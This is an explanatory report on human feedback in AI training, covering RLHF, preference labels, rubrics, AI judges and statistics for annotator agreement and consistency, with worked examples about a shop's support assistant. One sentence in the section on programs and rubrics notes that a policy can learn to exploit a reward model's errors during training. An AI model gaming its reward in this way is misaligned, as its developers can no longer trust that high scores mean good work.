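# Human feedback quality in deployed AI systems: consistency, reliability and the trade-off with machine autonomy

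## Where human judgement enters an AI system

Human feedback is any judgement by a person that developers use to train, test or control an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some of it comes from annotators, who label data or judge a model's outputs for training or testing. An annotator may be a crowd worker, a contractor or an expert such as a lawyer. The rest comes from users and employees who click a button under an answer, correct a draft or approve an action once a product is running.

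A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers try to correct for the difference in a second stage, post-training, and most human judgement enters there or after release.

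A customer-service assistant for an online shop is a convenient example. Such assistants already resolve a substantial share of customer-service conversations from start to finish, according to *CARE* (2026), a paper on improving them. Suppose a customer writes that a pair of headphones broke forty days after delivery and asks for a refund. The shop gives refunds for thirty days and replaces faulty goods for two years. A good assistant has to find both rules and explain them without annoying the customer, and perhaps open a warranty claim in the shop's records.

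### Example answers and preference labels

The most direct way to teach the assistant is to show it example replies. An annotator reads the message about the headphones and writes the reply the assistant should give, and developers train the model to imitate many such replies. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and trained the model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the texts a model responds to).

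Examples can also come from ordinary work. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech recorded what its support staff did on screen and trained a small model to predict their next step. The trained model picked the right type of action in 79% of test cases, compared with 48% for the best general-purpose model tested, which worked from written instructions alone. The staff evidently knew a good deal about the job that the instructions left out.

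In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert says a core reason developers collect comparisons is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. A preference label records that a judge found one of two model answers better than the other. In the headphones example, answer A might explain that the refund period has ended and offer a replacement under the warranty, while answer B apologises warmly and promises a refund that the shop will not pay. An annotator who knows the rules chooses A. The label is relative, so A need not be a good answer.

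### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical score for it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the score from people's comparisons of outputs, in four steps.

1. Developers give the model a prompt and sample two answers.
2. An annotator reads both and records a preference label.
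3. From many such labels, developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers in place of a person.
4. Developers train the policy, which is the model that users will meet, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up the second step by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, they also penalised the policy for drifting far from the model they had started with, because a reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble those it learned from. Annotators preferred the answers of the final 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The judgements of a few dozen people had changed how a commercial system behaved, and Ouyang and colleagues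 acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of that group, mostly annotators and researchers, rather than those of humanity at large.

The third step needs a rule for turning choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B by the difference between the scores:

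P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that judges choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

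Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B, so less probable labels affect the scores more.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Developers score each answer by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, and use this score in the Bradley-Terry formula to train the policy.

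Both methods assume that one number can represent how good an answer is. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that this number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, and that people's preferences change with context and with how the question is framed. The formula will produce scores from any set of choices, even inconsistent ones.

### Programs, rubrics and AI judges

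By 2026 much of the reward in training no longer comes from people choosing between two answers. When a task has a checkable result, a program can supply the reward by testing whether the mathematical answer matches or the code runs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, such a program gives the same answer the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a reward model is an approximation whose errors a policy can learn to exploit during training. For the shop's assistant, a program could check that the warranty claim carries the right order number. People still decide what to check, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much.

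Such a check cannot cover most of the conversation about the headphones. *CARE* says that no verifier certifies a whole customer-service conversation as correct. Developers increasingly use rubrics for such conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs, each of which a judge can apply independently and reproducibly. The most detailed rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reply mention the two-year warranty?" and "Does it avoid promising a refund?" An AI judge, a language model that labels or grades outputs in place of a person, can answer each question, and a program combines the answers into a reward. The training then depends heavily on how well the AI judge grades.

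The Chinese developer DeepSeek relies heavily on AI judgement in place of human judgement. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the model series of that name, rule-based checks and test cases can handle tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by rubrics. Training improves the policy's judging alongside its answers. DeepSeek says this takes only a minimal set of diverse human annotations. It is hard to establish how far other companies have done the same because, as Lambert notes, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

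AI systems still need human workers, but demand has shifted towards experts. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows professionals who do this work. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people who invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and listed in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Dzieza explains that software can test whether code runs, but no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write one.

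Katya's employer was Mercor, a company that recruits such experts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor had hired 30,000 contractors the year before, paying them an average of $86 an hour to grade AI work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. By September the average had reached $111, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and Mercor's chief executive said demand from AI laboratories was three to four times what the company could supply. These are Mercor's own figures, and the company benefits if experts seem scarce, but the rise in pay also suggests that they are.

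Rubrics may not capture expert judgement better than plain comparisons do. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks using both methods. The researchers had prompted a model to write each answer at one of three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Comparisons recovered that order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Rubric scores reached only 0.15 and took more than twice as long. The experiment covers one profession and artificial differences in quality, but it suggests that a longer list of criteria does not necessarily produce a better measurement.

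### Feedback and approval in the running product

Once the assistant is deployed, its users also judge its answers. The most common method is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer. Some products show two answers and ask which is better. Companies may use this feedback only to compare models, or they may train on it. For example, Anthropic (2026) states that the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

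Employees can give richer feedback than customers because they know the rules. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 support staff at Airbnb judged suggested replies while handling more than 5,000 real cases. They chose between two replies, recorded whether they had used one and why, scored the relevance of the help documents behind it, and flagged missing documents. All of this went into retraining. Failed cases can also be used for training. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a workflow in which people and AI reviewers examine these cases and developers turn them into new preference pairs.

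Approval comes last, when the assistant is about to act. T-Tech's system first ran as a "copilot". It carried out harmless steps by itself, such as opening a screen, but staff had to accept or correct any step that affected the customer, such as sending a message or ending the chat. Each decision determined what the system did in that case and also became a label for later training. T-Tech then trained a second model on those labels to estimate how likely staff were to accept a proposed step. The system now acts alone when the estimate is high. Otherwise it escalates, passing the case to a person to decide.

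### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid, and human labels can have the same flaw. Yang and colleagues observe that even high agreement between judges does not guarantee validity, because all of them may be responding to surface cues that have little to do with quality.

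When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on Airbnb data, using replies that staff had clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the match between the documents it cited and those that people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the replies that staff had gone on to use raised the match to 0.137 but reduced helpfulness somewhat. The preference labels had measured how good a reply seemed, which is not quite the same as whether it relied on the right documents. Rejections can be misread in a similar way. At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues estimate that 37.2% of them reflected an operator's own preference or an optional step rather than a mistake by the model.

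Label errors also differ in how they affect training, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. Random errors fall equally in all directions, so they tend to average out. If answer A has a true lead of 1 over answer B and annotators misclick on one label in ten, A's share of the labels drops from 73% to 68% and its fitted lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. A still ranks higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

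Systematic label error pushes labels in one direction. Suppose the annotators make no random errors but all prefer long, warm apologies, strongly enough to add 1.5 to B's score. B then scores half a point higher than A, and A gets only 38% of the labels. Training the reward model on ten times as many labels would only make it more certain to score B, which promises the refund, above A. Lambert lists length, formatting and agreement with the user's views among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

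Annotators sometimes disagree without either being wrong. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish slips and misread instructions from genuine differences in what people value. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. If one customer wants a brief answer and another wants sympathy, better annotator training will not make them agree.

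### Autonomy and the cost of attention

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or checking. T-Tech increased its system's autonomy in stages. The system first watched staff work, then proposed steps for them to approve, and then acted alone in the clearer cases. In a trial with roughly 15,000 customers in each group, this selective version completed 45% of sessions without an operator and cut operators' active time per customer from 227 seconds to 139. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in the correctness of the outcomes.

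Human attention is costly and limited. A small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 by Lambert's account, and buyers often discard much of the early batches. Yang and colleagues valued the legal judgements behind their 30 tasks at about $48,500. Staff who must approve every step have less time for the difficult ones. The trade-off between human checking and autonomy therefore depends on where a person's attention improves the result, which can vary within a single product. When T-Tech stopped requiring a person to confirm the end of every session, operator time fell from 188 seconds to 150 and measured correctness did not change significantly, although an average could hide a rare but serious mistake. In copilot mode, however, operators accepted only about half of the messages the model proposed sending to customers, so their attention changed what customers read.

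## Measuring agreement between annotators

A company that pays for labels rarely knows the correct ones in advance, so it cannot check its annotators' work against them. Instead, it can give the same items to several people and see how often their labels match. This is called inter-annotator agreement, and it is the usual evidence that human feedback is reliable. In the examples below, two annotators label the same 100 replies from the shop assistant. They label a reply "harmful" if it could make the customer lose money or a legal right, and "safe" otherwise.

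### Four agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the annotators' labels match. If two annotators match on 90 of 100 replies, it is 90%. The figure is easy to understand and suits a quick check, but some of the matches may be due to chance. Two people who labelled replies by tossing coins would still match on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

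κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. If one calls 60% of replies harmful and the other 50%, both would say "harmful" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of replies and "safe" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa is suited to two annotators who both label every item using unordered categories. A weighted version for ordered scores counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

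Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It calculates the share of label pairs that match for each item, then averages that share over all items. It estimates chance agreement from the overall proportion of each label, regardless of who assigned it. Different people can therefore label different items, as often happens in crowd work, provided that every item has the same number of labels.

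Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the disagreement you would get by pairing labels at random across the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits projects where people skip items or leave halfway. The analyst also chooses how much each kind of mismatch counts. For scores from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

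### Rare categories and fixed cut-offs

Two batches of 100 replies can have the same percentage agreement and very different kappas.

| | Harmful replies common | Harmful replies rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 45 | 0 |
| Both say "safe" | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first annotator says "harmful" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second annotator says "harmful" | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
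| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

When harmful replies are common, each annotator calls half of the batch harmful. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. When harmful replies are rare, each annotator calls 5 replies harmful and 95 safe. Chance agreement rises to 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

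The negative value points to a real failure, despite the 90% agreement. Whenever one annotator called a reply harmful, the other called it safe. If the shop wanted the labels to find harmful replies, it has learned almost nothing from them.

Published data contain even more extreme cases. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a person's remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly 0. On another question, both annotators approved all 400 items, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

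Kappa can also rank two results in the opposite order from percentage agreement. For the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), pairs of trained annotators classified research papers. They agreed 89.8% of the time on one question, which gave a kappa of 0.87, and 95.8% of the time on another, which gave a kappa of only 0.72. The formula implies that chance agreement was about 23% on the first question and 85% on the second.

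Fixed cut-offs for kappa mislead because kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on how accurate the annotators are. In 1977, the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a widely used scale on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They chose these bands by personal judgement and gave no evidence for them. Suppose two annotators each judge about 85% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently. If half of the replies are harmful, their kappa is 0.49. If 5% are harmful, it is 0.15, which is "slight" on the scale, although the annotators are just as accurate.

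Critics also object that kappa's chance correction can discount agreement that annotators did not reach by guessing. Annotators who call 95% of replies safe may have read every one carefully. It is safer to report the full table of counts, or at least the agreement on each category. One such measure is macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, uses because it is less sensitive to unbalanced labels than raw agreement. The F1 for a category is twice the number of items that both annotators put there, divided by the sum of the two annotators' totals for that category. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores. It is 0.90 for the batch where harmful replies are common. For the other batch it is 0.47, the average of 0.95 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful". Annotators who assigned labels at random, but at the same rates, would score about 0.50.

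### What agreement implies about accuracy

On a two-way choice with a correct answer, two annotators match when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.75 this gives 0.5625 + 0.0625, or about 63%. Agreement of 63% implies that each annotator is right about 75% of the time, and agreement of 90% implies about 95%. The equation has a second solution, since two people who are each wrong 75% of the time also agree on about 63% of items. Choosing the first solution requires some outside reason to think that the annotators do better than chance.

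It also requires the annotators to be equally accurate. The 63% figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, and is how often the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right only about 66%.

Shared biases do more damage. Suppose that 30% of the shop's comparisons are between a long, warm apology and a correct reply, and both annotators always choose the apology. In the other 70%, each is independently right nine times out of ten. They agree on 87% of all comparisons, so the formula would give an accuracy of 93%, but their true accuracy is 63%. Something similar may have happened in the Anthropic data, where crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Two annotators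 who never click the links will agree on the wrong answer.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine leading AI models from seven families as judges on questions that had each been labelled by 100 people. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes held about as much information as two independent ones.

The disagreement rate limits two annotators' average accuracy even if their errors aren't independent. When they disagree on a two-way question that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. With 37% disagreement, their average accuracy can be at most 81.5%, and it could be as low as 18.5% if both were wrong every time they agreed. These limits don't apply to matters of taste, which have no correct answer.

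### Agreement rates in real feedback data

Early work on human feedback for language models found that people agree on roughly seven comparisons in ten. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that annotators comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group hired without a screening test. The screening tested for sensitivity to harmful content and to different groups' preferences, which does not necessarily make people agree more often.

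Anthropic's 63% agreement rate was low by comparison, as its researchers acknowledged. They had selected crowdworkers for their writing quality without filtering them by agreement. The figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample.

Agreement can be somewhat higher in recent preference data. It was around 80% in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 legal preference pairs. That figure comes from 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so sampling error alone could shift it by ten points in either direction.

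Including or excluding ties can considerably change measured agreement. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of generated images and could declare a tie. When two of them both picked a winner, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time. With ties included as a third label, Fleiss's kappa was 0.49. Leaving out ties removes many of the close cases, so readers can't interpret an agreement rate well without knowing how ties were treated.

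Experts do not agree much more often than crowdworkers. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experts compare finished work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement was 70.8%, with half credit given when one expert declared a tie and another picked a winner. The researchers considered the usual statistics less suitable for such ordered scores, although weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle them.

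Physicians show the same pattern. HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which doctors decide whether a model's answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgements were "met", chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, so kappa is only roughly 0.36.

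Very little of this disagreement came from strict or lenient individuals. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the seven most unusual physicians' votes reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being judged explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the case and on how a particular physician read it that day, including any inconsistency within one person. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Rewriting unclear cases should therefore help more than replacing physicians, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that unclear cases explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

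Agreement also depends on the gap in quality between the answers. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for weaker models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examined how people and models judge long answers, found that agreement rose when the systems being compared were more distinct. Agreement should therefore fall as a company's models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, even if its annotators work just as carefully.

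### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect people to agree more readily on which answer is better than on how good an answer is. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (CoMeDi workshop, 2025), using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Thirty-three graduate students worked in both formats at different times, with two students judging each pair. In one format, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was.

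Agreement was similar for single scores and graded choices, with weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43. The researchers then converted the single scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Kappa was 0.38 for these indirect choices and 0.40 for the direct ones.

The two formats nevertheless produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, with "no preference" as a possible result. The pairs that caused the sharpest disagreements overlapped by only about a quarter between the formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and choices measure related but different things. The students' instructions were deliberately general and did not define quality, so a project with a detailed guide might find a closer match.

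Experts who judged aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave single scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with single scores. The experts used the 1-to-5 scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

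These habits may explain part of the apparent conflict between the two studies. An annotator who marks everything one point lower than a colleague will disagree with that colleague on nearly every score, but may rank the answers in the same order. Converting scores into choices, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did, removes this disagreement. Asking annotators to compare answers directly also avoids it, but cannot show when both answers are bad.

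Low agreement on single scores can have causes beyond the scale itself. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 replies for how well an assistant supported people's control over their own decisions, with about five scores per reply. Alpha between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32. The researchers who inspected the results thought many workers lacked the knowledge or time for the task.

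### How many annotators an item needs

More annotators help when their mistakes differ. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the annotators and researchers had all been equally accurate and had made mistakes independently, agreement would have been about 78%, so their mistakes were probably not strongly correlated. But each extra label on one item leaves one fewer for other items.

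In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed number of labels among items in tests that compare two models. For example, 1,000 labels could cover 1,000 items once each or 50 items twenty times each. The team built a simulator in which they knew which model was better.

1. For each item, the simulator draws the probability of each label from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. One comment might have a 70% chance of the label "toxic", another 10%.
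2. It generates K human labels for the item from those probabilities.
3. It generates model A's labels from the same probabilities, so A imitates the human population perfectly. It mixes random noise into the probabilities for model B, which makes B worse.
4. A metric compares both models with the human labels, and a significance test checks whether A's lead is larger than luck would usually produce.

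The team varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and K from 1 to 500, using data on toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive language and job-related tweets. The best way to divide the budget depended mainly on the metric.

One metric was accuracy, or how often the model's majority label matched the human majority label. At a noise level of 30%, one or two annotators per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The toxicity data needed 2,500 labels, each on a different comment. Another metric, total variation, compares the share of people who chose each label with the model's share. With this metric, 1,000 labels were enough for the toxicity data, and 120 annotators per comment gave the clearest result. The best number of annotators per item ranged from 40 to 240 across the five datasets.

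A majority vote gives a comment the same label whether six or nine people in ten call it toxic. Accuracy depends only on that label, so money spent on additional annotators to measure the split more precisely would be better spent on new items. Total variation depends on the split itself, which three annotators can measure only coarsely because they can produce just four possible splits.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty summarise the work as showing that the customary one to five annotators per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can suffice. The advice to use more than ten applies to tests of how opinion is distributed. At 120 labels per comment, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments, which is too few for any shop to judge its assistant, however precisely it knew what people thought of each reply.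 Pandita and colleagues did not check the results against newly collected data because they could not afford to.

The shop should therefore choose the number of annotators according to what it wants to find out. One or two annotators who know the refund rule can check whether replies state it correctly, and they should check as many replies as the shop can afford. If the shop wants to know what share of customers would find a reply cold, it needs dozens of people to rate each reply.

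The original simulation treated every label as if it came from a new person. Real annotators label many items, and a strict annotator affects all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels while keeping track of who gave each one. For the toxicity data, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For a metric based on label shares, the best number of annotators per comment rose from 9 to 20. Many labels from a few people therefore contain less information than the same number from more people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when Anthropic's researchers reviewed their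 work.

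## Whether one person gives the same answer twice

When two annotators label the same reply differently, they may hold different views, or each may be unsure and might answer differently another day. Inter-annotator agreement cannot distinguish these cases, because each person usually labels an item only once. Intra-annotator consistency is how often one annotator gives the same label to the same or an equivalent item on separate occasions. Researchers seldom measure it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation.

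### Four tests of consistency

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four tests. Each changes something that should not matter and checks whether the annotator's answer stays the same.

Asking an annotator to score the same item twice tests whether their answer is stable. If a shop's annotator scores a reply about headphones 80 out of 100 today and 40 in two weeks, neither score is a reliable measure of the reply's quality. The gap has to be long enough for the annotator to forget the earlier answer. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 56 papers, most of which either repeated items within one session or did not make the interval clear. Two of the studies they reviewed found that people contradicted themselves more as the gap grew.

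Asking people to label the same items again takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make them tired and careless, which lowers the consistency being measured. If the gap between rounds is long, annotators may also learn in the meantime. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares labels that the same people gave before and after a project on recognising social influence, and a label that changed over that time may be a correction rather than an inconsistency.

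Rewording an item tests whether the answer depends on phrasing. Someone who calls a request dangerous when it is written in technical language, but harmless when it is written in plain language, is reacting to the words. The two versions must mean the same thing. "Is this reply accurate?" and "Is this reply accurate and complete?" have different meanings because the second question adds a requirement.

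Researchers can catch annotators who favour a position by showing them the same two answers again in reverse order. If an annotator picks the left-hand answer both times, the label reflects the answer's position on the screen rather than the annotator's preference.

Researchers can also use different items to test whether an annotator applies one value consistently. The shop could show an annotator replies about headphones, a late parcel and a cancelled order, each mentioning a legal right the customer had not asked about. An annotator who rewards this in one reply and marks it down in another may have no settled view, or may see a difference between the cases that the researcher missed.

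None of these tests detects a person who consistently misreads the criterion. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "friendly" will prefer the long, warm apology today and in two weeks, in either order, however the shop words the complaint and whatever the product, so the labels will be reliable but not valid. To find this error, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criterion, or checking statistically whether different groups use the same item differently.

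### How often people change their answers

Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then to label the same texts again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The rate was lowest for judging sentiment (69.2%) and highest for deciding whether a word refers to something (80.5%). Each person's rate was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers cannot explain the average. The researchers chose texts because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so consistency should be higher on ordinary data.

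Two different annotators agreed on 66.7% of the same texts and disagreed on about 33%. Annotators disagreed with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time. If they had no lasting differences of opinion and were all equally inconsistent, they would disagree with each other exactly as often as with themselves. Most of the disagreement between annotators in this small sample could therefore have come from individual inconsistency.

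An average repeat rate of 74% can describe very different annotators. If a person choosing between two labels gives their usual one with probability p, they give the same label twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², the same formula as for agreement between two annotators. The 74.4% rate for offensive language fits a person who gives their usual label 85% of the time on every text. It fits almost as well a person who is completely consistent on half of the texts and chooses at random on the other half, which gives 75%. More care might help the first person, but in the second case the texts labelled at random should be rewritten or dropped, and finding them requires results for each text.

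Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to find the cause of a disagreement by measuring both whether people agree with each other and whether each person gives the same answer twice. People who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. The idea is sensible, but the experiment did not confirm it. Researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and these categories were not significantly related to the measured consistency. The test was weak, however, because the researchers who sorted the texts agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

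People's answers are much steadier on some tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators still agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.33), as would be expected if people apply stable but different standards.

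Even experts do not always give the same answer twice. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares three readings of the same Sumerian myths by one expert, made between five weeks and ten months apart. The expert divided each myth into segments in much the same places, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but often labelled the segments differently, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot be the reason. One reader of ancient myths is only an illustration, but the case shows that a person can be consistent on one part of a task and not on another.

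### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Psychologists and political scientists have studied inconsistent answers for decades. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be answering without having an opinion. Such answers are known as non-attitudes.

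The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. The preference can therefore depend on how the question is asked. A person may choose A over B, yet give B the higher score when rating each on a scale. This may explain why the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment often made choices that did not match their own scores.

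Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both problems affect the data behind RLHF, and that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but expect more trouble with judgements about harm, politics or emotional support.

Their evidence comes from two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer from an assistant would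 be.

Neither dataset was a planned test of consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats.

1. A small language model turned every prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The researchers paired prompts that the same person had rated and whose numbers were close. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical.
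3. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the usual shifts.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The researchers then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 with the same prompt, answer and model, where the scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases into four types.

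| Type | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The user writes "Hello" and the model greets them and offers help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The model stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (a misread answer or task) | 4 (9%) | The model repeats the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 |
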